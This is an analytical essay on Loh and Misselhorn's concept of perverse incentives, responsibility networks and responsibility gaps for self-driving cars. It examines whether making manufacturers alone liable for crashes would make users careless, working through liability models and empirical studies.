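# Loh and Misselhorn on perverse incentives, and the case against holding only manufacturers liable for autonomous cars

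## Who could answer for a self-driving car's crash

*Autonomous Driving and Perverse Incentives* is a paper by the philosophers Wulf Loh and Catrin Misselhorn. It appeared online in 2018 and in print in the journal *Philosophy and Technology* in 2019. They define a perverse incentive as a feature of an action, technology or policy that invites behaviour which defeats the primary goal of those who introduced it. They apply this concept to self-driving cars and conclude that makers, users and others form a "responsibility network" whose members must all work for traffic safety. The paper also comes up in connection with an objection to manufacturer-only liability, a rule under which the maker alone pays for harm that occurs while the car drives itself, whatever the user did. The objection is that users who never pay for a crash have less reason to prevent one. It does not appear in the paper's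 abstract or in the abstract Misselhorn and Loh wrote for a conference. It applies their concept to a question of law, and a reader can accept their definition and still reject the objection.

### What the human still has to do

How much a user can do to prevent a crash depends on how much of the driving the car has taken over. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sets out the usual six-level scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, explains the human's share of the work at each level in a one-page chart, *Levels of Automation*.

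| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the human must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Gives warnings or momentary emergency help | Drive and watch the road |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Either steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout; the human is still the driver |
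| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Handles all the driving until it can no longer operate | Stay available and take over on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Handles all the driving within limited service areas | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Handles all the driving on all roads in all conditions | Nothing |

The levels describe the role the design gives the human, which may differ from what the human actually does. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The level also depends on which feature is in use, so the same car can run at level 2 on the motorway and at level 0 in town.

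Loh and Misselhorn use a coarser division, calling every vehicle up to level 4 "partially autonomous" and only level 5 "fully autonomous". A driverless taxi that has to stay within one city is therefore partially autonomous, as is a car whose driver must keep watching the road. The difference between those two vehicles matters more for liability than the difference between levels 4 and 5, because a level 4 occupant already has no driving to neglect.

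Both kinds of vehicle were in wide use in late 2026. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a level 2 system, and the driver is responsible for the car at all times, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that the company now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving because Germany had called the old name misleading; the American name has not changed. In November, Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that Tesla's fine print still requires the 93-year-old in its advertisement to watch the road.

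Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries passengers without a driver. Its service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and in October the company opened it to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*) used state regulators' data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day. Waymo's cars are empty for nearly half their miles, so on those miles there is not even an occupant who could be careless.

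The word "user" therefore covers both a Tesla owner, who supervises the car, and a Waymo customer, who sits in the back. Private buyers still have to supervise their cars, since NHTSA advises that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Someone can be responsible for a crash in several senses. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish causal, moral and role responsibility. They set the law aside, but legal liability is a fourth kind.

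A person is causally responsible for a harm if they played a part in the events that led to it. Lauwaert and Oimann describe a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of toxin, which kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her.

If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would be morally responsible too, meaning that it would be fitting to blame or punish her, whether or not anyone did. On the classical account, moral responsibility requires a causal link to the harm, the capacity to weigh up and make a decision, and knowledge of what the decision may lead to. Ignorance is not always an excuse. A driver who runs a red light without knowing the rule is still responsible for the resulting accident, because drivers have a duty to know the rule. Some philosophers add a control condition, which says that a person must also be able to influence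 events once they are under way. Lauwaert and Oimann reject this condition, and much of the dispute about autonomous machines depends on whether control is required.

Legal liability determines who must pay, and it can arise without fault. In several European countries, the holder of a vehicle (roughly, its keeper) is strictly liable, meaning that the victim need not show that the holder did anything wrong. Lohmann (2016), in *Liability Issues Concerning Self-Driving Vehicles*, considers this a workable basis for compensating the victims of self-driving cars.

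Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent harm, and it usually comes with a role. Lauwaert and Oimann call this role responsibility. A scientist, for example, ought to check her tubes for cracks before anything goes wrong. Someone who fails in such a duty may later be blamed. Loh and Misselhorn's network mostly concerns this kind of responsibility, since working for traffic safety means preventing future crashes.

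All four can fall on different parties in a single accident. Lauwaert and Oimann mention a self-driving car that hits a cyclist, and the details added here are invented. Suppose the car is a level 4 vehicle owned by a delivery firm, in a country with strict liability for holders. At dusk its software fails to recognise a cyclist and the car injures her. The maker had found this fault a month earlier and sent out a fix. The employee who looks after the car read the notice, understood the danger, and put off installing the fix.

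The software's error is the nearest cause of the injury. The employee is the best candidate for moral blame because they knew of the risk and could have removed it. The firm, as the car's holder, has to pay even if its managers did everything that anyone could ask of them. The maker has most of the duty to prevent the next such crash, for instance by disabling self-driving in its cars until they have the correction. Manufacturer-only liability would change only who pays, from the firm to the maker, and the employee would be just as blameworthy.

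### Matthias's responsibility gap

In that example there was someone to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that with machines that learn there may be nobody, and gave the problem the name "responsibility gap". His argument can take this form:

1. The maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does only if that person can predict and control its behaviour.
2. The maker or operator of an autonomous, learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict its future behaviour.
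3. So neither of them is responsible, morally or legally, for the harm that this behaviour causes.
4. The machine cannot bear the responsibility itself.
5. Giving up such machines is not a realistic option.
6. So there will be harms for which no one is responsible, and the traditional ways of ascribing responsibility cannot close the gap.

Premise 1 restates the control condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Matthias holds that the less people can directly control or intervene in what a technology does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. Premise 2 rests on a change in how engineers build software. In conventional programming a person writes each instruction, whereas with a neural network the programmer chooses a structure and a training method, and the behaviour comes from the data. Matthias thinks programmers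 give up control in steps as they make this change, until what they create is closer to an organism than a tool. Lauwaert and Oimann support premise 4 for present machines on the ground that there is no point in blaming something that blame cannot affect.

The claim that there is a responsibility gap is stronger than the claim that we don't know whom to blame. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. An assistant boatman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ferry was poorly designed. Lauwaert and Oimann use the disaster to illustrate the "problem of many hands", in which several people are responsible and it is hard to work out how much each should answer for. In a true responsibility gap, no investigation could find a responsible person, because there isn't one.

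The argument barely applies to a level 2 car, where a human has the duty to watch and the means to brake, but it fits level 4 much better. It is also more plausible about blame than about money. Premise 1 is false of strict liability, which makes people pay for harm they could neither foresee nor control. A legislature can therefore fill a gap in the law by making someone liable, though it still has to decide whom.

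### Who could pay

Traditionally, the user answers for a crash. A 2019 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that in most American states a victim can recover damages from a driver who failed to act as a reasonable driver would have. That rule suits level 2 cars, but a passenger in a level 4 car does no driving for a court to judge. European holder liability avoids this problem because it makes the car's keeper liable without requiring bad driving.

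The manufacturer already pays under product liability if the victim can show a defect. An operator, a company that runs a fleet, could pay as a taxi firm does. Waymo both develops the driving system and operates the fleet, so the choice between developer and operator hardly arises in its case.

The last candidate is an insurance pool, which pays victims from contributions. Whoever pays first does not necessarily bear the final cost. German motor insurers can try to recover what they have paid from the manufacturer, but *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* argues that they may not do so, because they may lack the engineering knowledge and because they would erode their own business if they all did it systematically. The article proposes making product defects easier to prove and removing some exclusions from product liability.

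### The case for the maker alone

Two American law professors, Abraham and Rabin, made the fullest argument for moving the cost to makers in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). They proposed a system called Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility, which they also summarized in Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2018). It would cover level 4 and 5 vehicles once these make up about a quarter of all registered vehicles. Makers would pay into a fund that compensates anyone who suffers bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of such a vehicle. The benefits would include unlimited medical expenses, up to $1 million for lost wages and up to $1 million for a death. In exchange, victims would give up the right to sue over defects, much as injured workers did when workers' compensation replaced lawsuits against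 employers.

The main reason to hold the maker liable is that it controls the design, so liability gives it an incentive to make the car safer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a maker sells a million cars, which have 200 crashes over their lifetime at $1 million each, or $200 per car. A sensor that costs $60 per car would prevent half of the crashes, saving $100 per car. A maker that pays for crashes would therefore gain $40 per car by fitting the sensor. If it doesn't pay for them, it would spend the $60 and gain nothing, unless buyers were willing to pay extra for safety.

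Negligence law would produce the same result if courts could always tell that the sensor was worth its price. The Cato Institute article concedes this but argues that courts are not good at making such judgments. Abraham and Rabin expect these judgments to get harder as driving software grows more complex and keeps changing through machine learning. A manufacturer that pays for every crash does not need a court to decide which precautions are worth buying.

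The maker can also spread the cost. In the example, an injured person would face a loss of $1 million, while the maker can add $200 to the price of each car. Abraham told the University of Virginia School of Law in an interview that the burden would be modest, because self-driving cars were forecast to cut the accident rate by as much as 80 percent. He also said that owners would save on liability insurance. Some crashes will happen however good the design is, and under negligence law the price of the car never includes their cost. Under the makers' fund it would, and buyers would take that cost into account, which would affect the number of cars.

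Abraham said in the same interview that to win a product liability case over a self-driving car, a victim has to prove that something was wrong with the software, which is difficult and sometimes expensive. Under the proposal, an injured cyclist would need to show only that her injury arose from the vehicle's operation, unless the owner's negligence caused it. She could claim through the owner's insurer without proving a defect or working out whether a programmer or a parts supplier had made the mistake.

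These arguments do not depend on the maker being to blame, so they still apply even if Matthias is right about moral responsibility. But they assume that the car is the right place to look for the cause of a crash. Ellen Bublick, who reviewed the proposal for Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, noted that snow, road design and signals from nearby vehicles will also play a part in crashes, and that someone will still have to decide when to attribute an accident to the car. There is also little evidence that makers' liability would improve safety. The Cato Institute article, which proposes extending that liability to every new car, including those that humans drive, says only empirical research could show whether the safety benefits are more than theoretical.

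Abraham and Rabin themselves do not propose manufacturer-only liability. Their fund would not cover injuries caused by the owner's negligence, such as failing to upload a software update, tampering with the software or neglecting maintenance. Owners would still buy insurance for those cases. In the delivery firm's accident, the makers' fund would probably pay nothing, and the cyclist would have to claim against the firm. A strict manufacturer-only rule has no such exception, so the maker would pay for her injuries in full, even though it had sent out the correction that would have prevented them a month earlier.

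## Perverse incentives and the responsibility network in the paper

### What makes an incentive perverse

In economics, an incentive is perverse if it has undesirable results, especially ones its designers did not expect or want. Loh and Misselhorn define the term more narrowly, and each part of their definition excludes some cases.

The incentive has to be a feature of the action, technology or policy itself. If an icy winter causes more crashes after a self-driving car goes on sale, the car has not created any incentive.

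The feature must also invite behaviour, meaning that people change what they do in response to it. A software fault that makes cars swerve is a defect rather than an incentive, because it causes more crashes however the cars' users behave.

The behaviour must negate the primary goal, which is what the people introducing the technology ultimately want to achieve. A city might subsidise self-driving taxis mainly to reduce crashes and partly to attract tourists. If passengers leave the taxis so dirty that tourists avoid them, but crashes still fall, the behaviour does not meet this condition because it has undermined only a secondary goal.

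The usual illustration of a perverse incentive is the story behind the term "cobra effect", which the economist Horst Siebert coined in 2001. Loh and Misselhorn list his book *Der Kobra-Effekt* in their references. The British government in India, worried about the number of cobras in Delhi, is supposed to have offered a bounty for every dead one. People killed many snakes at first, but then some began to breed them for the income. When the government found out, it ended the scheme, and the breeders set their snakes free, which left more wild cobras than before.

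The relevant feature of the bounty policy is that it paid for any dead cobra, wherever the snake came from. While the breeders kept their snakes in captivity, the government wasted money, but the number of cobras on the streets did not increase. The policy defeated its goal only when the breeders released the snakes because the bounty had stopped. The story helps to explain the concept, but it is poor evidence that such things happen, because it is an anecdote and Siebert's book appeared more than fifty years after British rule ended.

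Misselhorn and Loh call perverse incentives a form of means-end irrationality, because the actor has chosen a means that makes its own end harder to reach. They distinguish these incentives from ordinary side effects, which a decision-maker can weigh against the main goal. If self-driving cars save lives but put taxi drivers out of work, a government can ask whether the gain justifies the loss. If it introduces the cars to save lives and more people die, there is no gain to weigh against the loss.

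Over-trust also differs from a perverse incentive, because someone who over-trusts a car has a false belief about what it can do, whereas an incentive can affect someone whose beliefs are all true. Better information would cure over-trust, but it would not stop a driver who follows the car in front more closely because she knows exactly how well her own car brakes by itself. Loh and Misselhorn cite Borenstein, Howard and Wagner, who list five things that may contribute to over-trust: a person's psychological disposition, cultural peculiarities, positivity biases, the design and behaviour of the system, and how consistent and predictable the system is.

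### Whose goal, and whose mistake

The driver who follows too closely may be behaving badly, but she isn't irrational. Loh and Misselhorn point out that the person who exploits an incentive need not share its primary goal. The cobra breeders wanted money and got it. The government made the mistake, because it paid for something that worked against its own purpose.

For Loh and Misselhorn, an incentive is perverse for an actor if it defeats the actor's own reasons for introducing the technology, whether or not those reasons were good. The same car can therefore create a perverse incentive from one actor's point of view and not from another's. Suppose a new model sells well but leads to more crashes because its users stop paying attention. A transport ministry that subsidised the car to save lives has defeated its own purpose, but a maker that wanted only profit has succeeded.

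Loh and Misselhorn knew of no philosophical work specifically on perverse incentives except Derek Parfit's discussion of self-defeating theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Such a theory gives people aims and tells them how to act. It is directly self-defeating if people who successfully follow it cause those aims to be "worse achieved", a phrase Loh and Misselhorn borrow. Self-defeat can be collective or individual, and Fullhart's *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (2023) gives an example of each.

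The collective example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two bank robbers sit in separate cells. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison, and if each betrays the other by talking, both get seven. If only one talks, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Each robber does better by talking, going free instead of serving one year if the other stays silent, and serving seven years instead of ten if the other talks. Under a theory that people should do what is best for themselves, both should therefore talk, and each serves seven years when they could have served one.

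The individual example concerns a young left-winger who knows that he will be a right-winger by the age of 60. Acting on his preferences at each age, he commits $50,000 to left-wing causes at 20 and gives $50,000 to right-wing causes at 60. The donations cancel out, and at both ages he would rather have given nothing than given to both sides.

Nobody in these cases lacks information or reasons badly. Parfit also describes indirect self-defeat, in which people achieve their aims less well because they try to follow the theory. For example, someone who always tries to do what is best for himself may end up without close friends. Fullhart notes that indirect self-defeat can arise simply because people don't know enough.

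Loh and Misselhorn call perverse incentives directly self-defeating, but the comparison with Parfit is loose. Suppose a regulator's rule is to approve whatever makes the roads safer. She approves an autonomous car because she misjudges the drivers, who become so careless that crashes increase. If she had known this would happen, following her rule would have meant rejecting the car. She tried to follow the rule and failed, which on Parfit's definitions is closer to indirect self-defeat. The objection to what she did is still sound, since she had no reason to choose a means that undermined its only purpose.

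Fullhart argues that self-defeat alone is no reason to reject a theory, because the theory may still be consistent and able to guide action. This does little to weaken Loh and Misselhorn's argument, because they use the idea of self-defeat to criticise particular technologies and policies rather than theories. For example, a bounty meant to reduce the number of cobras is a bad policy if it produces more of them, whichever theory of self-interest is right.

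### How much carelessness it takes

An incentive can work against a goal without defeating it. Loh and Misselhorn describe three "ideal-typical" phases of adverse incentives, which become perverse only in the last phase. They add that the first phase need not lead to the third. Perverse incentives often develop gradually, and close monitoring can prevent them at an early stage. In their conference abstract, Misselhorn and Loh call the phases "quantitative levels". This term fits the idea of a threshold better, because a perverse incentive differs from other adverse incentives in how much damage the behaviour it encourages does.

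Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 100 crashes a year without self-driving cars and would have 60 with them if everyone behaved as before. If users grow careless and the number rises to 75, the cars prevent 25 crashes instead of 40. If it rises to 95, they prevent only 5. The incentive is adverse in both cases, but the roads are still safer than they would be without the cars. If the number rises to 110, there are ten more crashes than there would be without the cars, and the incentive is perverse.

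With 95 crashes, the government may still decide that preventing five isn't worth what the technology costs. The cars would then be a poor purchase but not self-defeating, because they would still reduce crashes. With 110 crashes, a government that wanted the cars only for safety would be wrong to accept them even for free.

The right comparison is with what would have happened without the technology, which may differ from what happened the year before. If ordinary cars would have improved enough to bring crashes down to 90, then 95 is already past the threshold. The amount of driving also matters, because Loh and Misselhorn measure traffic safety in accidents per mile. Suppose the 100 crashes happened over 100 million miles, and self-driving cars are so comfortable that people now travel 150 million. Then 110 crashes is about 73 per 100 million miles, so the roads are safer by this measure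 despite the ten extra crashes.

Loh and Misselhorn also use the statistical measure to answer an objection about who the victims are. The philosopher Patrick Lin has pointed out that self-driving cars would change who dies on the roads, even if fewer people died. Introducing them might therefore seem to trade some people's lives for others', which is hard to justify if, as John Taurek argued, suffering does not add up across people. Loh and Misselhorn reply briefly that traffic safety concerns the risk of dying in an accident, not any actual person's life, and they agree with Lin that nobody has a moral right not to be an accident victim.

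Users have to be very careless to cross the threshold. In the example, they have to cancel the whole benefit of the cars and then do further harm. Even the theory of risk homeostasis, which *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* discusses in connection with Israeli police records, does not predict that much carelessness. The theory holds that people respond to safety measures by taking more risks until they are back at the old level of risk, which would mean 100 crashes, not 110.

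Loh and Misselhorn do not show that any self-driving car has crossed it. They rely on confidential interviews with people who had first-hand evidence and wanted to remain anonymous. They knew of no systematic study of the phenomenon. They say they are mainly interested in whether such incentives are possible and what would follow ethically, and only secondarily in how common they are.

A few reliable informants can support a claim about what is possible. But readers cannot question these informants, and some Tesla owners in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, a later interview study, reported the opposite effect, saying that Autopilot had made them calmer and less inclined to speed. Interviews cannot establish whether a country has 95 crashes or 110. That would take crash data and a good estimate of what would have happened without the cars.

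### The responsibility network

Loh and Misselhorn cannot fault a manufacturer that wants only profit if they judge it only by its own reasons. To fault it, they need the responsibility network, an idea Wulf Loh had already developed with the philosopher Janina Loh.

Janina Loh and Wulf Loh (2017), in *Autonomy and Responsibility in Hybrid Systems*, distribute responsibility among the engineers, the driver and the driving system. They treat the driver and the car together as a "hybrid system", which can have a responsibility of its own. As Schwendinger (2024) explains in *It wasn't me. Responsibility for accidents with autonomous vehicles*, they hold the car, along with its makers and developers, responsible for standard driving. The driver is responsible for morally relevant decisions, because it would be paternalistic for a company to make them all on the driver's behalf. This division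 applies only while the car has something like a driver, since a passenger in a robotaxi has no such decisions to make.

Janina Loh's *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019) describes these networks more fully, taking the concept from the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser. The networks are very large and combine several kinds of responsibility, and it is often hard to say who is responsible for what. One party can have several positions at once. For example, it may be responsible for one matter and judge how others handled another. Loh's main example is road traffic, where the network includes drivers, car owners, sellers, programmers, lawyers, driving instructors, pedestrians and the general public.

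Members of the network are responsible to the extent that they have the necessary capacities. In *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, Coeckelbergh and Janina Loh (2020) list these as autonomy, judgement and the ability to communicate. All three come in degrees, so responsibility does too. Janina Loh (2019) concludes that a self-driving car has too little of them to bear responsibility when better qualified humans are available. The car still belongs to the network as something for which others are responsible.

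Loh and Misselhorn suggest that such networks may reduce or even solve the problem of many hands, which arose in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. But a company can accept that it belongs to the road traffic network and still not know what it has to do. Coeckelbergh and Loh doubt that replacing the individual with a network is enough if the rest of the traditional concept of responsibility stays the same.

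### From different goals to a shared duty

The argument that connects the network to traffic safety can take this form:

1. The actors who make, introduce and use self-driving cars have different goals, and for some of them traffic safety is not the primary one.
2. These actors form a responsibility network.
3. The common primary goal of this network is traffic safety.
4. Every member of a responsibility network has a responsibility to act on its common primary goal.
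5. So every one of these actors has a responsibility to act for traffic safety, including those with other goals.

Premise 3 is open to doubt. Janina Loh mentions several aims in road traffic, among them getting from A to B "safely, efficiently, and as quickly as possible" and making roads pleasant to look at. If safety came first, people would stay at home, because that would prevent more crashes than self-driving software could. The premise is more plausible as a claim about why a society would replace ordinary cars with self-driving ones, since ordinary cars already get people from A to B. Even so, many people might want the change so that they could work or sleep on the way.

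Premise 4 is harder to defend. A maker wants profit and a commuter wants to rest, and it isn't obvious why either should serve a network's goal just because they are part of the network. An atheist who caters a church wedding takes part in an event with a religious purpose but has no duty to promote religion. Loh and Misselhorn cannot reply that the maker and the commuter are being irrational, because both may be serving their own goals well.

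They might appeal to self-interest, since everyone benefits from safe roads. But users can be like Parfit's prisoners. Each may gain by paying less attention, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone stayed alert. Makers and buyers can also share an interest in making other people less safe. According to *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019), makers want sales and customers want to protect themselves, so makers can program cars to shift risk from passengers to third parties. Suppose that such a program saves 10 passengers a year but kills 15 pedestrians. It would serve the interests of the maker and its customers while causing a net increase of five deaths a year.

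Advertising is another possible ground for the duty. Loh and Misselhorn expect makers to market self-driving cars as good for traffic safety, as Tesla has done with Autopilot. A company that attracts customers with this promise can hardly object when others hold it to that promise. But this ground doesn't apply to the commuter, who has promised nothing, or to a maker that advertises only comfort.

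The best support for premise 4 is that people who put others at risk owe them some care, whatever their own goals are. A self-driving car can hit a pedestrian who gained nothing from its journey. Loh and Misselhorn's remark about motorcycles fits this explanation. Motorcycle accidents mainly harm the riders, which gives liberal societies, which try not to be paternalistic, a reason not to ban motorcycles. The danger to other people justifies demanding safety from the maker and the commuter, whereas the caterer endangers nobody by ignoring the religious purpose of the wedding.

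If this is right, the duty does not come from the network, because people would owe each other care on the roads even if they formed no network. The network can still help divide the work: the maker can correct the software in every car, the owner can install the correction, and a supervising driver can brake. The duty is also weaker than the one in premise 4, since avoiding unreasonable risks to others demands less than making their safety a goal. A commuter asleep in a well-maintained level 4 car may already have met this weaker duty. Premise 4 might also require her to buy the safest car she can afford, or to take the train.

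## Whether manufacturer-only liability makes users careless

### The objection in premises

People who owe each other care on the roads may still need a reason to take it, and having to pay for a crash is one such reason. The objection to manufacturer-only liability is that the rule takes this reason away from users. It can take this form:

1. Users of a self-driving car can still do things that make a crash less likely.
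2. The prospect of paying for a crash moves them to do these things.
3. Manufacturer-only liability removes that prospect.
4. The care that users stop taking would have prevented more harm than the improvements makers add because they now pay for every crash.
5. So manufacturer-only liability makes the roads less safe.

The first three premises describe moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the harm. They show at most that the rule creates an adverse incentive. The incentive is perverse in Loh and Misselhorn's sense only if premise 4 is also true, because then a rule meant to improve safety would reduce it. A legislature that mainly wanted to compensate victims quickly could accept all five statements and still achieve that goal.

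The law professor Eric Talley comes closest to making this argument. In his draft working paper *Automatorts* (2019), he considers a rule under which the maker pays in full even if someone else's carelessness contributed to the crash. He argues that other drivers, pedestrians and cyclists would then take far too few precautions, and that letting the maker raise their negligence as a defence can correct this. But his argument concerns people outside the autonomous car, and extending it to the car's users would require rejecting his assumption that they have given up most of their ability to take precautions on the road.

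### When the maker and the user can both prevent harm

Suppose, using invented figures, that a car's expected harm to other people is 100. The user can reduce this harm by paying attention, the maker can reduce it by improving the design, and the two reductions add together.

| Precaution | Cost | Cut in harm to others | Cut in the user's own injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user pays attention | 10 | 30 | 5 |
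| The maker improves the design | 25 | 28 | 0 |

Each precaution prevents more harm than it costs, so the best outcome includes both. If only the maker is liable, it spends 25 to improve the design because doing so saves it 28. Staying attentive would cost the user 10 and gain them only 5, so they stop, and harm to others is 72. If only the user is liable, the user stays attentive but the maker doesn't improve the design, and harm to others is 70.

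In this example, switching from user liability to manufacturer-only liability is perverse if the goal is safety, because harm to others rises by 2 and the user's own injuries rise by 5. If the design improvement cut harm by 40 instead of 28, harm to others would fall from 70 to 60. The user would still stop paying attention and suffer 5 more in injuries, but total harm would fall by 5, so the incentive would be adverse but not perverse.

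With these numbers, no fixed split of liability gives both the user a reason to be attentive and the maker a reason to improve the design. If the user pays a share *s* of the harm to others, attention saves the user 30*s* + 5, which exceeds its cost of 10 only if *s* is above 1/6, or about 17 percent. Improving the design saves the maker 28(1 − *s*), which exceeds its cost of 25 only if *s* is below 3/28, or about 11 percent.

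The difficulty is that the user's and the maker's shares have to add up to the full harm. The economist Steven Shavell has proposed a solution to a similar problem for a future in which every car is autonomous. Under his proposal, as described in *Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment* (Dawid, Di and colleagues, 2023), owners would be strictly liable for every accident involving their cars but would pay the state instead of the victims. If the user and the maker in the example each had to pay for the full harm, with one of the payments going to the state, both would take their precautions. Drivers would need an explanation of why they and the manufacturer were both paying for the same injury.

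A careless-user defence achieves the same result without collecting damages twice. The maker pays unless the user failed in a defined duty, here the duty to pay attention. Users pay for the harm only if they were inattentive, so spending 10 on attention is clearly worthwhile for them. Because the maker expects users to be attentive, it expects to pay for all the remaining harm, so it improves the design and harm to others falls to 42.

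The defence works only if courts can tell whether a user was paying attention, though they need not be perfect. Suppose an inattentive user has to pay only for the extra 30 of harm, and courts detect inattention with probability *q*. Attention then saves the user 30*q* + 5, so it is worthwhile if *q* is above 1/6. Wrongly blaming attentive users does more damage. If courts blame them for more than 3/28 of the harm, the maker avoids enough liability to make the design improvement unprofitable. A camera that records the driver's gaze would help reduce both kinds of error, but it would also reduce the driver's privacy.

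### Three things the example leaves out

The example assumes that buyers ignore what they may have to pay after a crash. Dawid and colleagues cite Polinsky and Shavell's argument that firms have a strong incentive to make products safe even without product liability, because customers who bear the cost of accidents will pay less for a dangerous product. A well-informed buyer who was liable for all the harm would pay up to 28 extra for the better design, and the maker could profitably sell it for 26. User liability alone would then secure both precautions. But few buyers can judge driving software this well.

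The example also assumes that the maker can't influence the user. But a maker that pays for every crash has a reason to design the car to keep drivers attentive. Suppose a camera system that switches off self-driving when the driver looks away costs the maker 8. Drivers lose 10 by staying attentive and gain only 5, so the maker also has to cut its price by 5. It would give up 13 to save 30. Manufacturer-only liability would then produce both precautions, including the user's attention, without making the user liable. When monitoring is cheap and hard to fool, this is the best reply to the objection.

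Finally, legally liable users often do not pay the damages themselves. Dawid and colleagues assume that owners bear less than their nominal share of the damage because they are insured or lack the money, and that they bear a smaller fraction as the damage grows. If the user in the example is liable for everything but an insurer covers 90 percent, attention saves the user 3 in liability and 5 in injuries. This is less than its cost of 10, so the user stops being attentive even under user liability. Insurers can restore part of the incentive by charging more after a crash, but switching to manufacturer-only liability still reduces an insured driver's motive to be careful much less than premise 3 suggests.

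### What the user can still do

At level 2, premise 1 is plainly true. But manufacturer-only liability doesn't apply there, because the human is still the driver. If a legislature extended the rule to driver assistance, the objection to it would be very strong.

The objection that manufacturer-only liability makes users careless is strongest for level 3 cars, whose users must be ready to take over the driving. A user who sleeps, moves to the back seat or ignores a request to take over can cause a crash, and under a strict manufacturer-only rule would not pay for it.

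If the user in the example were a level 4 passenger, attention would cut harm by 0 instead of 30, so the passenger could sleep without adding to the harm. The owner can still maintain the car, install updates, avoid tampering with the software and decide when to use the car. The maker can enforce some of these tasks. In the delivery firm's accident, it could have disabled self-driving until the employee installed the fix.

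The maker has a harder time controlling how much the owner uses the car. A maker that sells cars outright can include the average cost of crashes in the price, but an owner who then drives twice as much creates more risk without paying more. A robotaxi company that charges by the mile does not have this problem.

### Evidence on attention and liability

Automation may make drivers less attentive whoever is liable for crashes. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) examined 290 occasions on which drivers switched Autopilot off on the highway. The drivers looked at the road less before they switched it off than afterwards. Their liability did not change at that moment, so it cannot explain the difference. The finding supports the worry about partial automation, but it is not evidence for or against premise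 2.

The best-known evidence on premise 2 comes from no-fault insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurers and have only a limited right to sue the other driver. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states from 1970 to 1998, when many adopted no-fault laws, and found that the laws increased road deaths. Loughran (2001), in *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents in the United States*, found no statistically significant effect on fatal accidents.

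This disagreement leaves premise 2 plausible but unproved for ordinary cars, and it is even less certain for self-driving cars. No-fault laws generally leave drivers liable for serious injuries, whereas manufacturer-only liability would free users of all liability, so its effect could be larger. But a level 4 passenger has far fewer ways to be careless than the drivers in these studies had.

### Other drivers around autonomous cars

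Self-driving cars may also change how other people drive. Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, model this as a three-level game. A lawmaker sets the standards of care, a single manufacturer then chooses how good its cars' sensors will be, and human drivers decide how carefully to drive. Each driver weighs the effort of taking care against a share of the expected crash loss. The autonomous cars are level 5, so the model doesn't cover how their users behave.

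When a human-driven car meets an autonomous one, the human's share of the loss is

*s*<sub>H</sub> = (σ<sub>H</sub>/*c*<sub>H</sub>) / (σ<sub>H</sub>/*c*<sub>H</sub> + σ<sub>A</sub>/*c*<sub>A</sub>),

where *c* is the care each side takes, σ is the standard the law sets for it, and H and A stand for the human and the autonomous car. If the standards are equal and the car takes twice as much care as the human, the human bears two thirds of the loss. Driving less carefully increases that share, so the human is never free of liability.

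Drivers in the model become less careful anyway. In the base simulation, the manufacturer improves its sensors as autonomous cars increase to about 70 percent of the market, and human drivers respond by taking less care around these cars than around other humans. Beyond 70 percent both trends reverse slightly, because better sensors no longer save the manufacturer enough to justify their price. Di and colleagues use "moral hazard" for any case in which a road user takes less care because others take more or because the road has become safer. *When Engineering Meets Economics*, by Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, defines the term more narrowly, requiring that someone can behave recklessly without bearing the full risk or cost.

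The total crash rate still falls as autonomous cars spread, because their better sensors prevent more crashes than careless drivers add. The incentive for human drivers to be careless is therefore adverse but well short of perverse. Their response also shows that carelessness can grow without any change in the liability rule.

These results come from a model and should be read with caution. Di and colleagues chose some parameters so that the game would have exactly one equilibrium, and they assumed that drivers can always recognise an autonomous car. They also calibrated the crash rate for human drivers using a study that recorded 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents. They give this rate as 0.08, but 69 divided by 8,295 is about 0.008, so the base simulation starts with human drivers crashing about ten times as often as the cited data imply. The model might still show drivers relaxing around safer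 cars if the rate were corrected, but its estimate of the safety gain is unreliable.

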